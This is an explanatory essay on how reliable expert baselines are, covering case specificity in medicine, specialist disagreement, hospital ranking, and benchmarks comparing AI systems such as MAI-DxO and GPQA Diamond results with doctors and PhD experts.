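A group at Michigan State University watched experienced doctors and students examine standardized patients, people trained to act out an illness, and asked them to think aloud. Norman (2005) explains in *Research in clinical reasoning* that everyone worked in much the same way, thinking of several possible diagnoses within minutes and then looking for evidence for or against each one. The difference was that the experts' early guesses were better. But success on one case poorly predicted success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If the correlation is 0.2 and scores are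 normally distributed, a doctor in the top half on one case has a 56% chance of being in the top half on the next.

The usual explanation for why doctors' performance varies from case to case is that they know some diseases much better than others. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, conclude that accuracy depends more on mastery of the subject than on strategy.

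Specialists working within their own field can be just as inconsistent. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), 18 board-certified anesthesiologists each managed two simulated emergencies, such as a toxic reaction to a local anesthetic and hidden internal bleeding. The correlation between their scores on the two emergencies was 0.21 for teamwork and decision-making and 0.22 for technical performance. With only 18 people, the 95% confidence interval for either figure runs from about −0.3 to 0.6.

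General ability matters too. In *Clinical competence*, Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007) compared medical students' final scores in ten clerkships, the hospital placements where they do their practical training. The correlations between clerkships were low to moderate, but specific knowledge alone couldn't explain the scores.

The term "case specificity" may also be misleading, because much of the inconsistency may be within cases rather than between them. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analyzed Canadian exams, each with about 35 written cases, taken by 6,342 graduating students. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions on the same case. For example, a student might order the wrong test for a patient but still choose the right treatment.

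### How many cases does a reliable exam need?

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all random error as one quantity. Generalizability theory separates that error by source, such as the choice of cases or raters, and predicts how reliable a test would be with more of either.

For the ten anesthesiologists who faced the same two emergencies, Sinz and colleagues divided the variance in behavioral scores into several parts. Lasting differences between people accounted for 1.10. Another 2.14 came from people doing better in one scenario than in the other, 0.42 from raters disagreeing about who was good, and 0.81 from everything left over. More scenarios shrink the second part, more raters shrink the third, and either shrinks the last:

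reliability = 1.10 ÷ (1.10 + 2.14 ÷ scenarios + 0.42 ÷ raters + 0.81 ÷ (scenarios × raters))

With two scenarios and two raters, this is 1.10 ÷ (1.10 + 1.07 + 0.21 + 0.20), or 0.43. The last column of the table uses the variances for the other eight people, who faced a different pair of emergencies.

| Scenarios | Raters | Reliability, first ten people | Reliability, other eight people |
|---|---|---|---|
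| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Sinz and colleagues concluded that a reliability of 0.70 would take more than 20 scenarios with two raters, and that adding raters would help little. Their variances suggest that ten scenarios are enough for the first group, but that two raters can't get the second group above 0.60 however many scenarios they score. The second group's raters disagreed about who had done well, and the same two people would keep disagreeing in every new scenario. Using a new pair of raters for each scenario would let those disagreements average out, and would raise the second group's reliability at ten scenarios from 0.52 to 0.76. All of these figures are rough, since the groups had only ten and eight people.

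Larger studies of students give similar numbers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, found a reliability of about 0.70 for 439 Korean students who spent 12 minutes on each of eight cases. They note that experts recommend at least 0.90 for certifying someone. Reaching 0.90 would take 31 cases by the Spearman-Brown formula, or more than six hours per student. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* also reports a reliability of 0.7 for an eight-station exam for trainee surgeons. It estimates that the exam would need 14 stations to pass 0.8, though only 13 candidates took it.

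Estimating a group's average takes fewer cases per doctor than ranking individuals, because one doctor's bad case offsets another's good one. But the choice of cases still affects the average if every doctor sees the same few. The eight anesthesiologists averaged 3.2 out of 9 on the anesthetic reaction and 5.9 on the bleeding. An evaluator who used only one of those scenarios could have made the same people look poor or fairly good, depending on which one it was.

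### How often do specialists disagree?

Doctors also disagree when they look at the same case. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared pathologists' readings with diagnoses agreed by a panel of three experts. Each of the 115 pathologists who completed the study read 60 slides without seeing anyone else's answers. Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the panel's diagnosis.

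Agreement depended heavily on the diagnosis. According to the pathologist Andrew Beck in *Progress in Medicine* (2015), it was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides and invasive cancer 10%, according to EBSCO's *Atypical Hyperplasia on Breast Biopsy may be Misinterpreted by Experienced Pathologists*. Atypia is rarer in ordinary practice. If it had made up 5% of the slides and the other diagnoses had stayed in the same proportions to one another, overall agreement would have been about 85%.

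The experts on the panel disagreed too. HealthDay reports that, working independently, all three gave the same diagnosis on 75% of slides, and that their individual readings matched the panel's final diagnosis 90.3% of the time. The second figure is inflated because each expert had helped decide that diagnosis. A fairer comparison would score each expert against a panel that excluded them.

Some of the disagreement comes from pathologists changing their own diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread the same biopsies after six months. They repeated their original diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% for atypia. They matched themselves on atypia about as often as Elmore's pathologists matched the panel, so differences in personal standards are unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement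 on atypia.

### Skill or caution?

Specialists may also disagree because they fear different mistakes. One radiologist might diagnose pneumonia at the slightest sign, to avoid missing a case, while another waits for clearer evidence to avoid treating healthy people.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found a way to separate such preferences from skill. Their study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022 and covers more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

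Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. The stricter one diagnoses pneumonia in 60 patients and catches 35 of the real cases, while the more cautious one diagnoses it in 100 and catches 42. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would always miss fewer cases.

But Chan explains in *Selection with Skills*, a talk about the research, that the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had a higher rate of missed cases among the patients they cleared. In the example, such a radiologist would diagnose 100 people and catch only 30 of the 50. Caution can't explain this, so the radiologists must differ in skill.

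Chan and colleagues estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Their model suggests that less skilled radiologists diagnose more because they are less sure of what they see. Radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so those who are less sure sensibly lower their threshold for diagnosis. The argument holds only if radiologists see similar patients, because a radiologist with sicker patients would both diagnose more and miss more.

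A simple accuracy score reflects both skill and caution. If the test counts both kinds of error equally but the experts have learned to avoid misses, their baseline will understate their skill. Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling experts how the test weights each kind of error, or by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

### Do credentials and experience predict skill?

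Evaluators usually choose doctors by their qualifications, reputation or years of practice. Ericsson (2008), a review by a psychologist who studied expert performance, describes such signs as only weakly related to observed performance. It cites research in which psychotherapists with more training and experience got no better results for their patients. Ericsson favored identifying experts by superior performance they can reproduce.

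To test reputation as a guide to skill, Kumar, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians*, asked internists at the University of Iowa to name the best diagnosticians among them. The 17 who got at least five nominations averaged 187.2 points on a questionnaire about diagnostic thinking, against 175.8 for 19 randomly chosen colleagues. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations would matter if it were real. The questionnaire is also a weak test of skill because it measures how doctors say they think, not whether their diagnoses are right.

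There is more evidence on years of practice, and it is less favorable. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai's 2005 review, *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, covered 62 studies. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Only two studies found a steady improvement on any measure. But most of the studies measured knowledge or adherence to guidelines, which favors recently trained doctors because they learned the current guidelines as students.

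Later studies compared patient death rates by the doctor's age. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) found that 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their hospital doctor was under 40, and 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or older. Age made no clear difference among doctors who treated many patients. *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues, 2018) found a slightly opposite pattern for surgeons, with patient death rates of 6.6% for surgeons under 40 and 6.3% for those 60 or older.

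How often a surgeon performs an operation is a better sign of skill than age. Birkmeyer, Stukel and colleagues (2003), in *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States*, found that patients who had part of the pancreas removed had 3.6 times the odds of dying if their surgeon did the operation rarely rather than often. For lung surgery, the ratio was only 1.24. Practice probably explains part of this, but good surgeons also attract more referrals, so high volume may partly result from skill.

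An evaluator recruiting doctors should ask how many cases like those on the test they have handled recently, because even a doctor with twenty years in practice may have seen very few.

### How to rank hospitals with few patients

Small caseloads make death counts noisy, even though counting deaths directly seems to avoid the problems with credentials. If 4% of patients die after an operation on average, a typical hospital that performs it 50 times has a 13% chance of recording no deaths.

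Health researchers correct for this by pulling each hospital's or surgeon's death rate toward the average, and pulling those based on fewer cases further. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2010) call this reliability adjustment in *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality*. It works like Kelley's formula with a separate reliability for each hospital.

Suppose hospitals' true death rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The variance from luck for a single patient is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384, which is 150 times the variance between hospitals. The reliability of a hospital's observed death rate is then n / (n + 150), where n is its number of operations. The four hospitals below are invented.

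| Hospital | Deaths / operations | Raw rate | Reliability | Adjusted rate | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 50 | 0% | 0.25 | 3.0% | 1st, then 2nd |
| B | 12 / 600 | 2% | 0.80 | 2.4% | 2nd, then 1st |
| C | 27 / 450 | 6% | 0.75 | 5.5% | 3rd, then 4th |
| D | 4 / 50 | 8% | 0.25 | 5.0% | 4th, then 3rd |

Hospital A loses first place because 50 operations are weak evidence of excellence. Hospital D escapes last place for the same reason.

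The adjustment can make small hospitals look better than they are, though, because it treats them as typical. If hospitals with few operations average 6%, the adjustment should move their rates toward 6%. With the same reliability, A's estimate rises to 4.5% and D's to 6.5%, which puts D last again.

### Why are chess ratings more stable?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career studying experts' errors and Klein had spent his studying their successes, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with prompt, clear feedback.

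Chess meets both conditions, since its rules never change and a bad move often loses a piece within minutes. Political forecasting is much less regular because each election or war differs from the last, and most people who make forecasts are never scored. The Good Judgment Project did score its forecasters, but they still had to wait about 100 days for a typical question to close.

The feedback doctors get varies by task. An anesthesiologist sees within minutes whether a drug has raised a patient's blood pressure, while a radiologist may never learn that a patient sent home had pneumonia. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without handwashing in between, and so infected them.

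These conditions help explain who becomes skilled, but how stable a score is also depends on how many results it includes. The table compares single results in the three fields. The chess figures assume one game, without draws, against an average member of the group. The forecasting figure is inferred from the 0.75 correlation between scores on two halves of the Good Judgment Project's questions.

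| Single result | Correlation with another | Results needed for a reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess game, all active players | 0.41 | 13 |
| Chess game, men rated 2000 or above | 0.11 | About 75 |
| Medical case | 0.1 to 0.3 | About 20 to 80 |
| Forecasting question | 0.12 | About 65 |

A doctor's result on one case predicts their result on the next about as poorly as a strong chess player's result in one game predicts the next game. Chess ratings are stable because players keep adding scored games that all test the same ability. Doctors may see thousands of patients, but nobody scores most of their decisions. A forecaster can answer 65 questions in a season, but next year's questions will be about different events, and accuracy carries over less well between seasons than within one.

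Medicine also seems to depend less on one measurable ability than chess does. Norman reports that the best single measure of chess expertise is memory for positions. Experts who look at a typical mid-game board for five seconds can put about 80% of the pieces back from memory. Most researchers who ran similar tests on doctors, using patient data, found no advantage for experts. Unlike a chess player, who has to keep track of every piece, a doctor gains little from remembering every detail about a patient.

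### When experts decide what counts as correct

For many medical questions, no later event shows who was right, so evaluators use experts' opinions as the answer key. Studies from 2026 found that those opinions can differ widely.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to score 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. The chatbots were responding to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30.

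The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage. On some factors, two psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized cultural context.

If the disagreement were random, averaging the three ratings would raise the reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging hides a real dispute about good care, and the gaps between the psychiatrists' average ratings support this view. But low correlations can also arise when the responses are similar in quality, and three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

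An AI system's score can change when a different expert judges its output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists judged which flags mattered, and their agreement was only slight to fair even though they had the same guidelines and transcripts. The system's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgment the researchers used.

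Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers settle disagreements about facts, such as whether a doctor's note includes an instruction to seek emergency care, and score the system against the result. For matters of judgment, such as whether the note is complete enough, they recommend keeping the individual ratings and reporting where the system falls within the range of clinicians' opinions.

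## Why do comparisons of AI with doctors give different answers?

Microsoft's diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO, has beaten doctors by very different margins. In 2025, Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO was over four times as accurate as a group of experienced physicians. A study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, found that it was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up, and 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on emergency cases. Its accuracy stayed between 80% and 86% in all three comparisons, so the margins differ mostly because the doctors' scores did.

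### How Microsoft tested MAI-DxO and the doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and can then ask questions, order tests and give a single diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and supplies the test results. If a test isn't in the file, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

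MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests.

The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone and could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They gave 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases and averaged 19.9% correct. MAI-DxO got 85.5% of all 304 cases right in its most accurate setup.

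Spending on tests explains little of this gap. The doctors ordered $2,963 worth of tests per case, while a cheaper setup of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% and spent about $2,400. Marking errors don't explain it either. A language model did the marking, and when doctors checked 112 of its decisions, they disagreed with five, usually because it was too strict. The AI systems tended to do better on the doctors' 56 cases than on the full set, so comparing their full-set scores with the doctors' scores slightly understated the AI's lead. Most of those 56 cases came out after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

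### How much do references and easier cases matter?

Microsoft announced the *Science* results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Park Jeong-min's Korean news article *Better Than a Doctor* (2026) gives the doctors' scores when they could use references such as textbooks and web searches, and when they couldn't.

| Comparison | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap in percentage points | AI score divided by doctors' |
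|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, very hard cases, no references | 20% | 80% to 85.5% | 60 to 66 | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| 2026, very hard cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 | 3.8 |
| 2026, very hard cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 47 | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 | 1.7 |

References raised the doctors' score by 14 points, a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap. The true benefit of ordinary references may be smaller, because some doctors in the newer study may have found the published case online or read an AI summary in their search results. If so, their 36% score partly reflects that help. Nori and colleagues had banned web searches to prevent both.

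Switching to emergency cases narrowed the gap by another 14 points, assuming those doctors had references too. The doctors gained 11 points and MAI-DxO lost three. Neither the lack of references nor the difficulty of the published cases can explain MAI-DxO's remaining 33-point lead, which is more than half of the original 61.

Ratios exaggerate how much changed. MAI-DxO's score fell from 3.8 times the doctors' to 1.7 times, which makes it seem that most of its advantage disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the phrase "more than twice as accurate", which matches the comparison in which doctors had references. That description is fairer than "four times", but it still covers only the hardest cases.

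A different AI system had a smaller lead on real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and two experienced physicians worked from patients' electronic records, using only the information available to the hospital at each stage. At triage, when a patient has just arrived, the model's diagnosis was exact or very close in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for the human baseline.

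The 12-point gap is a difference of nine patients. Its margin of error would be about 15 points each way if the model and the doctors made their mistakes on unrelated cases. The margin is narrower if they tended to get the same cases wrong, which seems likely. The model was also older than the one behind MAI-DxO's 2025 results, so the smaller lead can't be attributed to the choice of cases alone.

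### Were they the right doctors?

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions, and that the test denied them textbooks, colleagues and other normal resources. The first objection is weaker than the second, because the doctors' scores fell in a narrow range. They averaged 20%, none was above 41%, and none could be below zero. The margin of error for 21 people is therefore at most about 10 points, much smaller than the 60-point gap between the doctors and the AI.

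Luck probably inflated the top score of 41%. If all 21 doctors had a true score of 20% and answered 36 cases each, the highest score in the group would still be about 33% on average.

Smaller groups of doctors make comparisons less reliable. *AgentClinic*, another test with simulated patients, had three physicians, who averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. That range includes the scores of eight of the 11 AI models in the same comparison, so it is almost no help in judging which of them doctors would beat.

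The results also depend on who the doctors are. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared an AI agent called MIRA with two groups of doctors. One group had four board-certified doctors with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other had six, ranging from a resident who had just passed the German licensing exam to a cancer and blood specialist with 15 years' experience. Reporting both groups as "ten physicians" would hide these differences in training and experience.

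Even a large group of experienced generalists might be the wrong baseline for MAI-DxO. Park Jeong-min reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. For example, a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist rather than finishing the diagnosis alone.

Nori and colleagues largely accept this. They chose generalists because the cases come from all over medicine, and they agree that generalists would refer many of these cases to specialists in practice. But they reply that no single doctor could master the whole range, while the AI system combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They leave open whether evaluators should compare such a system with one doctor or with a hospital team.

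The reply works if the claim is that MAI-DxO diagnoses rare diseases better than a generalist working alone. That could matter a great deal in a remote clinic with no specialist to call. The reply doesn't support a claim that the system is better than the care patients with rare diseases get in a large hospital.

A specialist baseline would be awkward to set up, because assigning a case to a kidney specialist gives away part of the answer. One solution would be to let the generalist refer the patient to a specialist during the test and count the cost of the visit. That would test the generalist and specialist together without revealing in advance which specialist is needed.

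Specialists sometimes score lower than AI even in their own field. *LungDiag* compared an AI system for respiratory diseases with nine certified respiratory physicians on 110 patient records. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a disease's cases that are caught with the share of diagnoses of it that are correct. The AI system's first-choice diagnoses scored 0.745, while the best physician scored 0.541. Comparing the AI with the best physician favors the doctors, which makes the AI's lead more convincing.

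ChatGPT 4.0, a general-purpose system, scored only 0.440 on the same records, about the same as the specialists, who had lost to a system built for their field. MAI-DxO is newer and uses stronger models, and its margin over specialists could be anywhere between zero and the 47 points it had over generalists with references. Measuring that margin would require a direct test.

### What radiologists learned from reader studies

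Radiologists have compared computers with people for decades, usually in reader studies, where the computer and several radiologists, called readers, judge the same images. This way nobody gets an easier set, and researchers can see how much the readers differ.

The analysis normally treats the radiologists who read the images as a sample of all similar radiologists. The margin of error then covers variation between radiologists as well as between images. If an analysis leaves out the variation between radiologists, its results apply only to those who took part.

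Most reader studies measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a random image with cancer than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader gets 1.

*Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) pooled nine sets of readings by 101 radiologists. The AI system had an AUC of 0.840, and the radiologists averaged 0.814. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the system performed on par with the average radiologist. It scored higher than 62 of the radiologists, and the other 39 did at least as well as the system.

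*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared an AI system with only six radiologists. The system beat all six, with an AUC of 0.740 against their average of 0.625. Six people can't represent a profession very precisely, so this result is less decisive than it looks beside the earlier one. A system that is better than 61% of radiologists has a 5% chance of beating six drawn at random, so beating all six is compatible with nearly 40% of radiologists being better than the system.

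McKinney and colleagues counted cancers that doctors found up to 27 months after the mammogram, and some of those were probably invisible at the time. Harder images lower everyone's score, so the human averages of 0.814 and 0.625 don't mean that one group of radiologists was much worse. For the same reason, neither number works as a general "radiologist level" for judging a new system.

The same paper compared the AI system with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary clinical work. In the US data, the system's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower and its rate of missed cancers 9.4 points lower. In the British data, the improvements were only 1.2 and 2.7 points. One likely reason is that British readers get more practice. Britain's screening program expects them to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while the US requires 960 over two years.

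### Does the test setting change how doctors perform?

Radiologists behave somewhat differently in a study than at work. *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared nine radiologists' performance in the clinic with their performance on the same mammograms in a laboratory study. They did better on average in the clinic, and they also differed less from one another there. A laboratory baseline can therefore be too low, which favors the AI system. It can also make radiologists look less consistent with one another than they are in the clinic.

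Doctors may do worse in a study than in practice because their mistakes harm no one, and because a rating form may be unfamiliar to someone who normally decides whether to call a patient back. The doctors in the MAI-DxO study were in a similar position, typing questions to a language model about patients who weren't there. Nobody has measured how much this lowered their scores.

Results also depend on the mix of cases. Only about five in every 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, so an ordinary sample of that size would give readers very few cancers to find. Researchers therefore add images with disease to their test sets. About a quarter of the exams in the Rodriguez-Ruiz study showed cancer, roughly 50 times the usual share.

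Radiologists reading a test set with many cancers soon notice that cancer is common and look harder for it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

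This seems to contradict the laboratory effect, but the readers may have become more cautious rather than more skilled, which would also have caused more false alarms. Caution has less effect on the AUC, which depends on how well a reader ranks cancers above healthy images, not on how suspicious an image must look before they flag it. Gur and colleagues had found in 2003 that varying the share of diseased images from 2% to 28% made no clear difference to readers' AUC.

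The cases in MAI-DxO's first test were enriched for disease about as far as possible, since every patient had a condition that a leading journal's editors thought worth publishing. Doctors are right to suspect common illnesses first in a clinic, but the habit lowers their scores on these cases. Microsoft's team had also developed MAI-DxO on 248 earlier cases from the same series, whereas the 21 doctors didn't learn whether their answers were correct and so had little chance to adjust.

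A screening trial avoids both distortions because radiologists do their normal job on ordinary patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

The trial's main measure was how many women developed interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. According to The Pathologist, a trade magazine, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial found that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

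That is good evidence for using AI in screening, better than any reader study could give. But it compares radiologists with and without AI, so it can't show whether the AI system alone would beat a radiologist, which is what the reader studies tested.

### An AI audiologist and four blinded raters

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 practicing audiologists with an AI system on 58 simulated patients, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. A language model played the patients for both the audiologists and the AI system.

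Four audiologists then rated the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI. Two of them scored each transcript on 21 items, such as taking a history, interpreting tests and responding to emotions. The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the humans 2.96. The AI scored higher on all 58 cases.

Specialists often disagree about good care, so one rater with unusual tastes might distort such a result. A leave-one-rater-out check guards against this by repeating the comparison four times, leaving out a different rater's scores each time. The AI led by 1.35 points, so it was almost certain to stay ahead. If the four had shared the ratings equally and one had given every AI transcript a 5 and every human transcript a 1, the other three would still have put the AI ahead by nearly half a point on average.

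So no single rater can have produced the AI's lead. But dropping one rater can't reveal a preference that all four share, such as one for long, orderly answers. Removing the AI's name from the transcripts doesn't disguise its style, so raters may have guessed which ones it wrote.

The check also doesn't test how much the result depends on which 17 audiologists took part. They handled only three or four cases each on average, and the study calculated its very small p-value as if the 58 cases were independent. The lead is still too large for differences between audiologists to overturn it. Even if those differences caused all the variation in the human scores, the margin of error on the human average would be about 0.35 points.

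The AI had practiced against the raters' criteria, which is a more serious problem for the human baseline. It worked through 73 training cases, and after each attempt an automatic evaluator scored it on the same 21 items that the human raters later used. The system turned that feedback into 19 rules for conducting a consultation. Unless the audiologists had similar coaching, the AI was much better prepared to score well on those items.

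The results on individual items partly fit this explanation. The AI's biggest lead, 1.92 points, was on helping patients act on advice and giving them a written plan, which a simple rule can add to every consultation. There was no clear difference between the AI and the humans on avoiding made-up information. But some of the humans' lapses were more serious than a missing plan. Both raters faulted the handling of escalation, such as sending a patient on for urgent care, in 17 human consultations and only one AI consultation.

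The human baseline also changed with the language. Audiologists averaged 3.21 in English and 2.72 in Chinese, and the AI's lead grew from 0.91 to 1.75 points. Harsher rating of the Chinese cases can't fully explain the audiologists' lower scores, because the AI scored higher in Chinese than in English. The audiologists who took the Chinese cases may have been less skilled, less used to typed consultations, or trained to standards that the 21 scoring items don't cover. Giving both groups the scoring items and a few practice cases would help distinguish between these explanations.

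## How do science and biosecurity tests pick their experts?

The makers of written science tests choose questions as well as experts, and they often choose questions based on who answered them correctly. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers wanted questions that a web search couldn't answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields averaged 34%, despite having full web access and taking more than half an hour on average. Random guessing gets 25%. People with or studying for a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%.

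Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Two experts independently checked each question, and Diamond includes only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also reports that both experts had to be right.

If GPQA's makers had applied this rule strictly, those experts would have scored 100% on Diamond. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their score as 81.2%, so the makers must have allowed some exceptions. With two answers per question, 81.2% is about 322 right answers out of 396. The 74 wrong answers would affect more than a third of the questions if each fell on a different one. The makers may have excused mistakes that an expert recognized afterward. Margondai and colleagues report that the makers calculated a similar allowance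 for the whole test, where the experts' score rises from 65% to 74% after discounting errors the experts identified themselves.

### How much does the filter inflate the experts' score?

Suppose an expert has an 85% chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half of a test and a 45% chance for each question in the harder half, for an average of 65%. Two such experts will both be right on 72% of the easier questions and 20% of the harder ones. If the makers keep only the questions both experts get right, 78% of the new test will come from the easier half.

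The two original experts have a recorded score of 100% on this test, but new experts of equal skill would average about 76%. Of the 35-point rise in the recorded score, 11 points would also hold for new experts, because the remaining questions are easier for any expert. The other 24 points come from lucky guesses and from questions that happened to suit the original two.

The filter does remove many faulty questions, though, because two experts will seldom both choose an official answer that is wrong. Evaluators can keep this benefit and avoid the inflated score by giving the finished test to new experts.

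### Is the expert score 70% or 81%?

OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, according to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. Their score is usually quoted as 69.7%, but the origin of that figure is unclear. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, credits it to the GPQA paper, but a scientist's blog post, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), notes that it isn't in the preprint. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 70%, so the figure probably comes from OpenAI's own recruits.

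| Expert score | Who earned it | Questions | Did their answers help pick the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's original experts | Whole test | No |
| 74% | The same people, discounting errors they recognized | Whole test | No |
| 81.2% | The same people | Diamond | Yes |
| About 70% | OpenAI's recruits | Diamond | No |

The original experts scored 65% on the whole test and 81% on Diamond, a rise of 16 points. OpenAI's recruits scored 70% on Diamond, which is only about 5 points above 65%, or a little under a third of that rise. In the invented example, the new experts' gain was also a little under a third of the original experts' gain, at 11 points out of 35. Regression to the mean could therefore explain the whole gap between 81% and 70%, even if the two groups were equally good.

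But the recruits may also have been less skilled or less motivated. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, how long they had or what they earned. The company could have told these explanations apart by giving its recruits a sample of all GPQA questions, including those left out of Diamond. If they had scored 65% on that sample, like the original experts, the gap on Diamond would be due to question selection. A lower score would point to weaker recruits or less effort.

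The gap is probably too large to be chance. A score of 69.7% matches 138 correct answers out of 198, which would fit one answer per question. If so, the margin of error is about 6 points each way.

The blog post also objects that a biologist can't be expected to answer physics questions well, but OpenAI's recruits probably answered mostly within their own fields. The post estimates that scientists score about 55% outside their own field, assuming they get everything right within it. But GPQA's original experts got only 65% in their own fields, and skilled outsiders got 34%. Even someone with a perfect score in one field and 34% in the other two would average only 56% if each field had a third of the questions, and OpenAI's recruits did much better than that.

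### When did models pass the experts?

OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond in September 2024. OpenAI called it the first model to surpass human experts on the test because it beat the recruits' 70%, but it was still below the other expert score of 81.2%. Stanford HAI reports that o3 was the first model to pass that higher score, with 87.7% in late 2024. The choice of expert score therefore changed the date when a model first surpassed experts by only a few months.

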